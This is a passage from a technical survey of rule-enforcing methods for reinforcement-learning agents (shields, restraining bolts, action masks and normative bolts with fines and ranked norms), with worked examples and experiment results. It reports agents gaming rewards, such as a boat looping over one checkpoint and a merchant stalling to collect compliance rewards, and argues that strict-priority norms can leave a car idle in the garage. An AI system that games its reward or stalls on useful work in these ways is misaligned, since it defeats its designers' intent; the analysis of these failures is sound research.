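A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both in their 2017 preprint but keep only the post-posed shield in the version they presented at the AAAI conference in 2018. Either kind can use the same solved game. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) derives a post-posed shield by taking one action from a preemptive shield's list, preferably the agent's own choice if it is there.

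Könighofer and colleagues observe that several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a preemptive shield easy to add. A post-posed shield is easier to combine with other algorithms, and it also works on an agent that has finished learning. The agent needs no information about the shield. To keep more control, the agent can submit a ranking of actions instead of a single action, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If every ranked action is unsafe, the shield picks a safe action from outside the ranking.

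Replacing an action raises the question of what the agent should learn from it. Suppose the farm robot is at the exit with the gate open behind it. It chooses "leave", and the shield makes it close the gate instead. The robot updates its table entry for "close" with the reward it receives, as usual. For the entry for "leave", Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

- The robot can record a penalty, so that it learns to avoid the choice without ever having left the gate open.
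- The robot can record the reward that closing the gate brought.

Under the second option, the entries for "leave" and "close" approach the same value, because both choices end with the robot closing the gate. The robot may then keep choosing "leave", which does no harm as long as the shield replaces that choice. If someone removes the shield, the robot drives off and leaves the gate open. The first option makes this less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions. The penalty might be too small, for example, or the robot might seldom have been in that situation. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training. A preemptive shield has to stay on too, because the agent never tries the actions the shield removes and so learns nothing about them.

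A shielded agent can therefore comply with a norm indefinitely without having learned it. This is an advantage for critics who object to weighing violations against reward. The first option does add a number to the reward, but the size of that number doesn't affect whether the robot closes the gate. Könighofer and colleagues recommend basing the reward on the action that the shield carried out, because a shield that replaces actions can otherwise obscure the connection between the agent's choice and its reward.

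The shield should be on during training as well as after it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents that trained with a shield and agents that received one only afterwards, on systems that include a cruise control and an oil pump. The agents that trained with the shield performed better, possibly because the others had learned strategies that relied on unsafe actions, which the shield then blocked.

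### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. They also argue that learning still converges. All three results assume that the environment is a Markov decision process and that the abstraction allows everything the environment can do.

The shield's correctness follows from its construction. The play starts in the winning region, and the shield allows only actions that keep it there. The specification's error state lies outside that region, so the agent cannot break the rule unless the environment first does something the abstraction rules out. This guarantee holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm, because the proof makes no assumption about how the agent chooses among the allowed actions. It also covers situations the agent has never met, provided the abstraction includes them.

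To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues take any action that the shield blocks and construct a second environment that fits both the abstraction and the history so far. In this environment, everything the abstraction allows has some chance of happening, so an agent that took the blocked action would risk a violation whatever it did next. The shield cannot distinguish this environment from the real one, so it has to block the action.

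The shield therefore interferes as little as possible for a given abstraction, but the abstraction may be more cautious than the real environment requires. If the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, because the level could rise only to 98.5, but the shield would still forbid it. The game also does not account for how likely an event is, so a one-in-a-million event can block an action just as a common one can. Other researchers have since developed shields that allow a small probability of violation.

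The convergence argument treats the environment and the shield together as one larger Markov decision process. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes will also converge on this one, to the best policy that the shield permits. The argument requires that a post-posed shield with several safe replacements choose among them with fixed probabilities, and that the agent observe the shield's state. An agent that sees only the water level cannot predict whether the shield will let it open the valve at 50 litres, because that depends on how long the valve has been closed. For some simple rules, such as a ban on collisions, the agent does not need to observe the shield's state separately if its latest observation already includes everything the shield tracks. Without this information, the agent is just as safe, but its learning is no longer guaranteed to converge.

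The shield's safety guarantee depends on the abstraction being correct. If observations contradict the abstraction, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call the "paradise state", where the system wins automatically. For example, if the tank springs a leak and loses 5 litres in a second, the shield allows every action from then on. They justify this by saying that the system only has to behave correctly in environments that match the abstraction. The designer would have to add an alarm or a fallback for cases like the leak.

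### Early experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small simulated environments. The preprint covers the first five environments in the table, and the conference version replaces *Seaquest* with a maze modelled on *Pac-Man*.

| Environment | Rules | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | Do not hit walls; do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds |
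| 15 × 9 grid | Do not hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | Do not hit walls | 2 seconds |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface with enough oxygen and no rescued divers | not given |
| Water tank | Do not run dry or overflow; keep each valve setting for three seconds | under 1 second |
| *Pac-Man* maze | Do not hit the ghost | under 7 seconds |

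In most of these environments, the shielded agents also learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the water tank, both shielded and unshielded agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. The shielded *Pac-Man* agent cleared the maze from the first episode on. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations but did not affect the agent's performance.

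The 9 × 9 grid experiment compared an agent with a shield, an agent without one, and an agent without a shield that received a large penalty for unsafe actions. The shield sped up learning but the penalty did not, and the penalized agent was the only one that never reached the maximum reward. This supports the critics' doubts about relying on a penalty large enough to make violations unprofitable. The support is limited because the result comes from one penalty setting in one small grid, and Alshiekh and colleagues do not report trying other penalty sizes.

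Penalties also hurt performance when combined with a shield. In the 15 × 9 grid, the only version of the agent that found the best path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield rejected one. Agents that submitted a single action, or that were penalized for rejected actions, settled on worse paths but were just as safe. How an agent learns from replaced actions can therefore affect its performance without affecting its compliance.

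Könighofer and colleagues report a similar result in a more recent demonstration, in which a drone has to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone. They model the second drone as actively trying to collide with the first. Over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but the shielded agent never had a collision and learned in a fraction of the time. They attribute the difference to the shield taking over the hardest part of the task. They add that a shield can also slow learning, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent generalise.

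Conditions in the early experiments favoured shields in two ways. In both grid worlds, the abstraction described the environment exactly, so these tests could not show how a shield performs when its abstraction is wrong. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers from the game's internal state. Outside a simulator, sensors would have to supply this information, and a shield that received a wrong oxygen reading would enforce the rule at the wrong time.

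In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best agents then available violated most of them. Their shield uses the game's emulator to explore a limited number of steps ahead, instead of solving the complete game in advance, and it made the agents safer overall.

Large problems were already difficult in the original work on hardware. Bloem and colleagues computed the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second, but when they tried nine combinations of rules for the component that controls access to a chip's data bus, three had not finished after an hour. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, although real applications may need far more. They also note that researchers first applied shields for learning agents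 to computer games and have only recently begun to use them in robotics and autonomous driving.

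## Restraining bolts: an outside authority that rewards compliance

A restraining bolt doesn't need the model of the environment's possible behaviour that a designer needs to build a shield. It only has to detect whether a sequence of events follows the rule and reward the agent for sequences that do. De Giacomo and colleagues had in mind an authority that sets the rules independently of whoever builds the agent. The two may describe the world in different terms, so the agent has to learn to follow rules about things it cannot observe.

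### Two descriptions of one party

Their running example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot's inputs are its own position and the locations of the drinks, snacks and people, and it gets a reward for each delivery. It cannot tell guests apart or remember whom it has served, so it learns to take an item to somebody by the shortest route. The authority wants it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. Checking this requires information the robot lacks about who each guest is, how old they are and what they have already received. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could help to supply it.

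In the formal version, some features of each world state make up the agent's state s, and others make up ℓ, the true-or-false facts that appear in the authority's formulas. Events produce a sequence of states for the agent and a parallel sequence of facts for the bolt, and nobody has to write down how the two sequences are related.

The bolt itself is a list of formulas, each with a reward rᵢ. The formulas can be in LTLf or in LDLf (linear dynamic logic on finite traces), which adds regular expressions and can therefore state rules such as "check the fence on every even-numbered step". After each action, four things happen:

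1. The robot's sensors report its new state s′.
2. The bolt's sensors report the new facts ℓ′, and each automaton moves from its state qᵢ to a new state qᵢ′.
3. The bolt sends the robot the new automaton states, and adds rᵢ for every automaton that is now in an accepting state.
4. The robot updates its estimates for the pair (q, s), where q stands for all the automaton states together.

The total reward for the step is

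R″ = R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over all i for which qᵢ′ is accepting

For two guests, the automaton for the party rule needs 17 states. Each guest may have received nothing, a drink, a snack or both, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and one more state records a broken rule. The robot receives only a code for the current state. It can learn that in state 5 it should take a snack to the table by the window, without being told what state 5 stands for. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* that one extra integer variable in the agent's state is enough for any bolt.

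A prohibition such as the gate rule holds from the first step until the robot breaks it, so the bolt would reward the robot at every step until then, even for standing idle in the field. To prevent this, the authority can use a special fact, *Done*, that becomes true when the episode ends, and write the formula so that a sequence can satisfy it only then.

### Why the robot can do without the guests' ages

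Part of the robot's reward now depends on the past and on facts the robot cannot see, and ordinary learning algorithms are not designed for either. In their main theorem, De Giacomo and colleagues reduce the problem to an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are the pairs (q, s).

The restraining-bolt formulation starts with a process whose states are pairs (s, ℓ) and whose rewards depend on the whole history. The agent's policy may use only s and the automaton states. The product construction then adds the automaton states q to each pair, giving triples (q, s, ℓ), so that rewards no longer depend on the history.

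The last step removes ℓ. The reward depends on s, a, s′ and q′, but not on ℓ. The next automaton state depends on q and the new facts ℓ′, and again not on the old ones. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the value of a state is the same whatever ℓ is, and they average over the new facts to get

v(q, s) = Σ P(q′, s′ | q, s, a) [R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ v(q′, s′)]

where the sum runs over all q′ and s′, and a is the action that the policy picks. This is the standard equation for the value of a policy on the pairs (q, s), so an algorithm such as Q-learning can find the best one.

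At the party, what a guest has already received is part of q. A guest's age matters only when the robot serves that guest alcohol, and the robot finds out about it when the automaton moves to the broken state. After a few attempts, the robot learns that taking beer to the window table has a bad outcome, much as it would learn that a corridor is blocked.

The last step holds only if q and s already contain everything that the old facts reveal about what comes next, a condition the proof does not state. Old facts can help predict new ones, since a guest who is a minor now will still be a minor a moment later. Suppose the child sits at a different table every evening and the robot cannot see which. The outcome of serving beer at the window table then depends on something that is in neither q nor s, so the value of the state is not the same for every ℓ and the reduction fails. The party experiment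 meets the condition because the guests sit at fixed tables, so a table's location identifies the guest. If the seating varied, the robot would need more information from the bolt, or its best policy would be to serve everyone soft drinks.

### Training with a bolt

De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents in simulation, with the simulator, the bolt and the agent as three separate programs. The agents used n-step Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates from the actions the agent actually takes over several steps. They took a random action on about one step in five. To speed up learning, the bolt gave the agent part of a formula's reward early, as the formula's automaton made progress.

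In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The rule was to clear the columns from left to right. The agent's state contained the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction, but only the bolt had information about which bricks remained. In *Sapientino*, a children's game, a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5 × 7 grid and beeps to announce each visit. There are three cells of each of seven colours. The robot's state contained its position and heading, while the bolt registered the beeps and the colour of the cell. The 2020 summary adds results for a world modelled on *Minecraft*, where each task is a sequence of collecting resources and using tools.

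| Environment | Agent | Rule | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, 4 × 6 bricks | moves and fires upwards | clear columns from left to right | 5 minutes | rule satisfied |
| *Breakout*, 4 × 5 bricks | moves only | the same | 1 hour | rule satisfied |
| *Sapientino* | moves in any direction | visit two cells of each colour, colours in a fixed order | 3 minutes | 14 correct visits |
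| *Sapientino* | drives and turns | visit all three cells of each colour, colours in a fixed order | 1 hour | 21 correct visits |
| Party with two guests | serving robot | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes | 4 correct deliveries |
| *Minecraft*-like world | moves in any direction | complete 10 tasks | 5 minutes | tasks learned |
| *Minecraft*-like world | drives and turns | complete 10 tasks | 15 minutes | tasks learned |

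The party robot settled on a compliant policy after about one minute. The results are good evidence that separating the features works in practice. The same bolt worked for two *Breakout* agents with different abilities, and the *Sapientino* agent learned the *Minecraft* tasks with the same description of its own state.

The results are weaker evidence that a bolt makes agents obey when disobeying would earn more reward. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training would always find a policy consistent with the rule, so the table cannot show how often a bolt fails. In most of the environments, the agent also had little to gain by breaking the rule. The *Sapientino* robot had no other task to neglect, and the *Breakout* agent got the same reward for each brick whatever the order. An episode also ended as soon as the agent could no longer satisfy any formula, so a robot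 that served beer to the child lost all the deliveries it could have made afterwards as well as the bolt's reward. Outside the simulator, the party would continue and the robot could keep making deliveries.

The same group has also tried to derive the formula from behaviour instead of having an authority write it. In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (2020), De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues derive a logical specification from an expert's recorded behaviour and build it into a bolt for a second agent. The expert, the learner and the bolt can each use a different representation of the world. A person can read the formula, but like a learned reward, it can miss whatever the expert had no occasion to show. In later work, De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi treat the bolt as one kind of monitor that reads a coarser record of events than the agent does. For example,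 the monitor might register only deliveries, while the robot registers every movement.

### How large the reward has to be

De Giacomo and colleagues say, when describing their implementation, that with enough training the learned policy will in general satisfy the rule. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they do not guarantee compliance during training and give no hard guarantee afterwards. "You can't teach pigs to fly", they write, and an authority that can choose any features and any formula may well ask for something impossible. A failed attempt to compute a shield would reveal such a rule in advance, but with a bolt there is no warning and the agent just never receives the reward for complying.

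Formally verifying a finished policy also takes further work. De Giacomo and colleagues explain that it would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the authority's facts, which the agent does not need in order to learn with the bolt.

Even a rule that the agent can easily follow may lose out to the task. Suppose that the party robot earns 10 points in an evening by breaking the rule and 7 by following it. The bolt adds r for compliance, so following the rule is the better policy only if

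7 + r > 10, that is, r > 3

| Points per delivery | Bolt's reward | Total for breaking the rule | Total for following it | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 2 | 10 | 7 + 2 = 9 | break it |
| original | 4 | 10 | 7 + 4 = 11 | follow it |
| doubled | 4 | 20 | 14 + 4 = 18 | break it |

In the last row, the rule and the bolt are unchanged, but the robot's owner has doubled the reward for deliveries, perhaps to make the robot work faster. This has raised the threshold from 3 to 6, so the bolt no longer works, and the owner may not know it.

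Discounting and risk raise the threshold further. If the bolt gives its reward only at the end of an episode of 1,000 steps, then at γ = 0.999, the value used in the experiments, a reward of 4 is worth about 1.5 at the start. If the 10 and the 7 are also values at the start, the reward would have to be more than 8. To see the effect of risk, suppose one policy earns 7 and always complies, while another earns 10 and breaks the rule one evening in ten. Ignoring discounting, the safer policy is better only if 7 + r > 10 + 0.9r, so the bolt's reward r has to exceed 30.

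De Giacomo and colleagues say that the bolt needs only the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards to set its own on a suitable scale. They add in a footnote that finding the right factor is important but outside the paper's scope. Orders of magnitude are too coarse for a close fit, since 2 and 4 have the same order of magnitude but only 4 works. An authority can instead set a reward larger than necessary. If no policy can earn less than 0 or more than 10 from the task, any undiscounted reward above 10 for compliance outweighs what the agent could gain from a violation that is sure to happen. As with a large penalty, this works only as long as the bound on the task reward holds. Later bolts that penalize violations can compute the size of the penalties automatically.

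### Keeping the separate features but blocking the actions

In *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, including De Giacomo, drop the extra reward. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues had presented the method as a variant of the restraining bolt in a 2023 workshop paper, *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*.

The mask, as they call the new component, has its own sensors, like the bolt. For each action, the designer writes a formula about the past, and the agent can choose the action only when its formula is true. The formulas use two operators that look backwards. ⊖φ means that φ held at the previous step. φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") means that ψ held now or at some earlier step, and that φ has held at every step since then. For the farm robot, the condition for leaving the field is

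¬(¬close S open)

The part in brackets is true when the robot has opened the gate and has not closed it since, which is exactly when the gate automaton is in *owing*.

The mask needs only the present facts and the truth value of each part of its formulas at the previous step, so it does not have to store the robot's history. For example, φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. One stored bit is therefore enough for the gate, however long the day is.

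At the party, the mask restricts only the action "serve". The robot can serve when it stands by a guest and one of two conditions holds:

- it is holding a snack, and the guest has not yet had one;
- it is holding a drink, the guest has not yet had one, and either the drink contains no alcohol or the guest is not a minor.

Varricchione and colleagues compared a masked robot with one that had the 2019 bolt, on a 5 × 5 grid with four guests. They trained each robot ten times, for 4,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The robot with the bolt committed a median of 164.5 violations during training. The masked robot could not commit any, and it also collected more reward and learned to complete its deliveries sooner, probably because it had fewer actions to try. The robot with the bolt often acted at random during training, so its violation count is weak evidence of how often it would break the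 rule once fully trained.

A mask blocks forbidden actions regardless of the reward. If the owner doubles the reward for deliveries, the robot still cannot serve beer to the child. The guarantee holds from the first step of training, and Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn the best policy among those that comply. In their proof, the agent learns from its own state and the truth value of every part of the formulas, including facts such as whether a guest is a minor. This avoids the problem of the child who changes tables, but it exposes the authority's facts to the agent.

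In a second experiment, a boat was supposed to sail clockwise around a track. It lost 1 point for each step and gained 3 for each checkpoint it reached in the clockwise direction, so it could also collect points by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. An ordinary Q-learning agent learned to do that and scored 0 for actual progress. The mask let the boat move west, for example, only if the last checkpoint it had passed was the southern or eastern one. With similar conditions for the other directions, the boat learned to sail proper laps and reached the optimal score.

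In exchange for these guarantees, the designer has to work out in advance which actions would lead to a violation. The designer of a shield states only the rule, and the game against the environment yields the restrictions on actions. For the water tank, the mask's formulas are

open: level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → ⊖close ∧ ⊖⊖close)

close: level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → ⊖open ∧ ⊖⊖open)

Solving the game gives the same limits of 93 and 4 litres, but here a person has to find them by analysing the tank. The formulas are also easy to misapply. Suppose that the controller's only two actions are "open" and "close", so it must keep choosing "close" to keep the valve closed. It closes the valve at 4 litres, which the second formula allows, and a second later the level is 3.5. The second formula now forbids "close" because the level is below 4, and the first forbids "open" because the valve has been closed for only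 one second, so no action is left. The formulas make sense only as conditions on changing the setting. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available, and the designer has to ensure this. The backward search that produces a shield ensures it automatically.

They also prove that every shield has a corresponding mask that restricts the agent in the same way. The result assumes that the mask has access to the current state of the shield's abstraction, so it does not show that a mask can always replace the model. They recommend masks for rules that translate directly into conditions on actions, or when no abstraction is available.

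A mask also enforces only part of the party rule. It prevents a second drink, a second snack and alcohol for minors, but it doesn't make the robot serve anyone. The robot serves guests because its own reward function rewards deliveries. Without that reward, a masked robot could stay idle all evening without doing anything the mask forbids, whereas a bolt would still reward it for serving everyone.

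## Normative restraining bolts: fines for violations and priorities among norms

A bolt that rewards compliance causes problems when a norm applies only under some condition, as most do. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the car also complies whenever it drives on an empty road. The bolt therefore rewards the car for as long as it keeps driving around, and the rewards end when it arrives.

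Researchers at TU Wien have revised the bolt in three papers to address this and other problems that norms raise. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, had used a norm supervisor that reasons in a logic of obligations while the agent learns, whereas a bolt only looks up the next automaton state in a table.

### Why paying for compliance can stop the work

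In their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a small map for their travelling merchant. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, where bandits attack it, and has a rock, a tree and the market ahead. It earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. A norm forbids cutting wood, and the bolt pays r points for every step at which the merchant complies. They compare three policies:

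- The merchant fights its way out, takes only the ore and goes to market, collecting the bolt's reward ten times.
- It does the same but also cuts the tree, which costs it one payment.
- It stays where it is and keeps trying to escape from the bandits, which never works. After 15 attempts the game ends with a penalty of 50 points, but by then it has collected the bolt's reward 15 times.

With γ = 0.9, the first policy beats the second only if r is above 103.1 and beats the third only if r is below 60.0, so no reward meets both conditions.

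The calculation underestimates how strongly the original bolt discourages cutting the tree. It subtracts only one reward for doing so, but the automaton for "never cut wood" cannot leave its violation state, so a bolt as De Giacomo and colleagues defined it would give no reward for the rest of the journey. The lower limit then drops to about 22, and any reward between 22 and 60 works. But the upper limit depends on how long the merchant can stall. If it could make 60 attempts to escape instead of 15, the upper limit would fall to 21.8, and no reward would work. Neufeld and colleagues also saw this problem in their experiments, where agents prolonged their runs to collect more rewards and got stuck in cycles.

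If the bolt fines the merchant for cutting the tree and gives no reward for compliance, stalling no longer earns anything. Taking only the ore is then worth 75.4 points at the start and staying with the bandits is worth −10.3, however large the fine is. Any fine above 103.1 makes the compliant policy the best of the three.

The 2019 bolt has an option to give its reward only at the end of the episode, which would also stop the stalling. But a merchant that has cut one tree has then lost the whole reward and has no incentive from the bolt to spare the others, whereas a fine can apply to every tree it cuts.

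### Formulas for violations

Neufeld and colleagues call the new version a normative restraining bolt. It follows an idea of the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 reduced obligations to sanctions: an act is obligatory if failing to do it necessarily brings a sanction. The designer therefore needs a violation specification, a formula that becomes true exactly when the agent breaks the norm. Negating the formula for compliance produces one. For the norm "whenever β, do α", this gives

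¬□(β → α) = ◇(β ∧ ¬α)

In the table, α is what the norm requires, β is the condition that triggers it, and δ is the deadline. A punctual obligation applies only at the moment of the trigger. For a permission, α is the act a norm normally forbids under β₁, and β₂ is the extra condition that makes it acceptable.

| Type of norm | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | Hand over your goods when bandits attack |
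| Maintenance obligation | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | Keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account |
| Achievement obligation | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | Pay within 30 days of receiving the invoice |
| Permission as an exception | ◇(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂) | You may cut wood if you are not carrying any |

The bolt implements a permission by offsetting the fine with an equal reward. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points whenever it cut wood but gained 100 back if it was carrying no wood at the time. It cut wood exactly once. The agent cannot use the reward to gain points overall, because the reward's formula is true only when the agent also incurs the fine.

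For contrary-to-duty obligations, each norm needs its own formula and its own fine. Suppose one formula required the merchant to avoid dangerous areas and also to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it in one. This would be equivalent to requiring only that it avoid dangerous areas, since a merchant that does so never meets the bandits. A merchant that had entered a dangerous area would have broken the formula whatever it did next. With separate fines, it can still avoid the second one by handing over its goods. Neufeld and colleagues set a fine of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack there.

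An agent can violate a norm more than once, so the automaton resets after each violation. Without the reset, the bolt would fine the merchant at every step after its first violation, because a formula that starts with ◇ stays true once it has become true. A merchant that could not avoid one dangerous area would then have no reason to avoid the next. For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton returns to its starting state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force.

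These resets affect the gate rule, which has the same formula whether it counts as a maintenance or an achievement obligation. Suppose the farm robot leaves with the gate open, comes back an hour later and leaves again without closing it. If the rule is a maintenance obligation, the automaton returns to *owing* after the first fine, so the robot is fined twice. If it is an achievement obligation, the automaton returns to *clear* and the robot is fined only once, because the duty to close the gate lapses with the first fine. The robot then gains nothing by closing the gate late.

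In the 2024 tests, the merchant trained for 5,000 episodes under each set of norms. Without norms, it took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits. With the first two fines, it handed over its goods in a dangerous area it had to cross, then avoided a second one, although the route through that area offered more resources. With a fine of 50 for failing to reach the market by sunset, it took a shorter and less profitable route. Neufeld and colleagues found all these fines by trial and error.

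### One objective for each norm

A method of calculating the fines followed in 2025, when Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treated every norm as an objective of its own. "MORL" stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning. Let vᵢ be 1 at a step where the agent violates norm i and 0 otherwise, and let fᵢ be the fine for that norm. The agent's total reward for the step is the weighted sum

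R′ = R − f₁v₁ − f₂v₂ − … − f_N v_N

This is the same number as before, but the agent now keeps one Q-table for the task and one for each norm. Each entry in a norm's table is an estimate, with a minus sign, of how many violations of that norm will follow an action, with later violations counting for less. The agent multiplies each norm's entry by the fine, adds the results to the task's entry, and picks the action with the highest total.

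The separate tables make it possible to define the goal without mentioning fines. Write Vᵢ(s) for minus the expected discounted number of violations of norm i from state s onwards. A policy π* is maximally compliant if, for every norm i and every state s,

Vᵢ(s) under π* = the maximum of Vᵢ(s) over all policies

A maximally compliant policy minimises the discounted count of violations of each norm (Theorem 1). This follows almost directly from the definition, since maximising the negative of a count minimises the count.

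Theorem 2 shows that such a policy exists if, in every state, at least one action is optimal for all the norms at once. A policy that always picks such an action does as well as possible on each norm separately. The condition rules out dilemmas, in which the agent can obey one norm only by violating another. It fails, for example, if the only road to the market runs through a dangerous area and the merchant must both avoid danger and reach the market by sunset.

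### From a ranking of norms to the size of the fines

To handle dilemmas, the designer ranks the norms. The 2025 paper calls the result an ordered normative restraining bolt. It aims for a policy that is optimal for the highest-ranked norm and, among all such policies, optimal for the second, and so on. Theorem 3 proves that such a policy always exists, even when the norms conflict.

The designer supplies only the ranking, and an algorithm computes the fines in three steps before training begins:

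1. Convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of positive fines. For each, it records the expected violations of every norm and the task return. Ordinary value iteration computes one best value per state, whereas this version keeps a set of candidates.
2. From this set, the algorithm selects the policy that is best according to the ranking.
3. A linear program (a standard method of optimising a sum under linear constraints) finds the fines with the smallest total at which the selected policy beats every other candidate by a small margin.

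Suppose there is one norm and three candidate policies. One commits no violations and earns 40 points, another commits 0.5 violations on average and earns 60, and the last commits 2 and earns 75. The compliant policy beats the last one if

40 > 75 − 2f, that is, f > 17.5

and beats the middle one if

40 > 60 − 0.5f, that is, f > 40

The fine therefore has to be just above 40, because the occasional offender gains 20 points for half a violation, or 40 per violation. The habitual offender gains less per violation.

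By Theorem 4, every policy that is optimal under the computed fines obeys the ranking. Skalse and Abate's limit on weighted sums does not rule this out, because the fines only have to make the right policy optimal. However, standard value iteration requires the environment's transition probabilities, which a Q-learning agent with an ordinary bolt does not need. It also takes a lot of computing resources, with two conflicting norms on the merchant's small map requiring about 2.5 hours and somewhat less than 256 GB of memory.

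Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on norms from the earlier merchant experiments. The table compares the computed fines with those the group had found by hand.

| Norms | Fines by hand, 2024 | Computed fines, 2025 | What the merchant did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid danger; hand over goods if attacked there | 5 and 120 | 2.9 and 67.7 | Handed over its goods in the area it had to cross and avoided the next |
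| Do not cut wood; may do so if carrying none | 100, with a refund of 100 | 88.1, with a refund of 88.1 | Left the first tree, cut the second, then cut no more |
| Reach the market by sunset (higher priority); avoid danger | 50 for the sunset norm alone | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crossed one dangerous area, avoided the other and arrived in time |

When the only norm was to avoid danger, the merchant in the last case circled near its home until the game ended, because every route to the market began with a dangerous area. Fines remove the reward for stalling, but an agent may still stall if it cannot do its task without incurring a fine.

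In the last case, the norm with the higher priority has the smaller fine, so the ranking cannot come from the fines alone. The merchant also earns its ordinary reward for reaching the market, which presumably makes up the difference. If so, the fines produce the intended ranking only with this particular task reward. Multiplying both fines by ten might make the merchant stay at home and violate the higher-priority norm.

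Separate tables also let the designer switch a norm off by leaving its table out of the total, and on again by putting it back. In the wood-cutting test, the permission came into force only after 15 steps, so the merchant left the first tree alone. After such a change, the linear program may have to run again, but the computationally intensive search for candidates does not. However, the tables estimate what will happen if the agent keeps following the policy it learned under the old norms. If the tables are accurate, the agent's choices after a switch are at least as good under the new norms as its earlier choices, but retraining might find better ones.

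### What the guarantee covers

The 2025 paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a major AI conference. According to Robohub, the method guarantees that if the agent learns optimal behaviour, it will violate norms as little as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked ones.

A policy that violates the norms as little as possible can still violate them. The merchant that had to reach the market by sunset was following the best available policy when it crossed the dangerous area. The guarantee also applies to average behaviour, not to each run. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip and carry it into the neighbour's field, the best policy makes this rare, but it can still happen on any given day.

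A policy that postpones its violations can have a lower discounted count than one that commits fewer. At γ = 0.9, for example, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations ten steps from now count as about 0.7 together.

Unlike a shield's guarantee, this one does not cover training, when the agent has to break norms to learn the fines. After training, a bolted agent whose policy is nearly optimal may still violate norms more than necessary, because the linear program finds the smallest fines that work, which makes the compliant policy only slightly better than the next-best one. Larger fines would help when there is one norm, but when norms conflict, they can disrupt the priorities among them.

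### When strict priority leaves the car in the garage

The ordered bolt puts every norm strictly before the task, as Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study such an order by considering an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe option. Representing these preferences requires at least two numbers, one for safety and one for reward. In their illustration, an agent gives up a high reward on its right when going left is less risky, but goes right where both directions are equally safe.

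Neufeld and colleagues argued in 2026 that this order fails when every useful action carries some risk. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip involves a small chance of a collision, and staying in the garage involves none. Under strict priority the car never leaves the garage, however safely it can drive. It would not even take an injured person to hospital, because the norm to do so ranks lower. This problem probably did not appear in the merchant's game because little was left to chance there, and even attempts to escape from the bandits always failed.

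Their alternative is to score whole policies and let the designer decide how strict the ranking should be. Each norm gets a rank w, with higher numbers for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The score of a policy is

average task score ÷ highest possible score + the sum over all norms of bʷ × the average share of possible violations avoided

The designer chooses b. A large b approaches strict priority, and b = 1 gives every norm the same weight as the task. Suppose one policy avoids 97% of violations of a rank-2 norm and 60% of violations of a rank-1 norm, while another avoids 96% and 90%. At b = 10, leaving out the task, they score 103 and 105, so the second is better. At b = 100 they score 9,760 and 9,690, so the first is better because of its extra percentage point on the higher-ranked norm.

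In an experiment with two norms of different rank, increasing b slightly improved compliance with the higher norm but greatly increased violations of the lower one. Neufeld and colleagues took the policies from a single search at b = 10 and rescored them for other values of b. The experiment supports the claim about lower norms, but the claim that an agent may abandon its task rests on the argument about the car.

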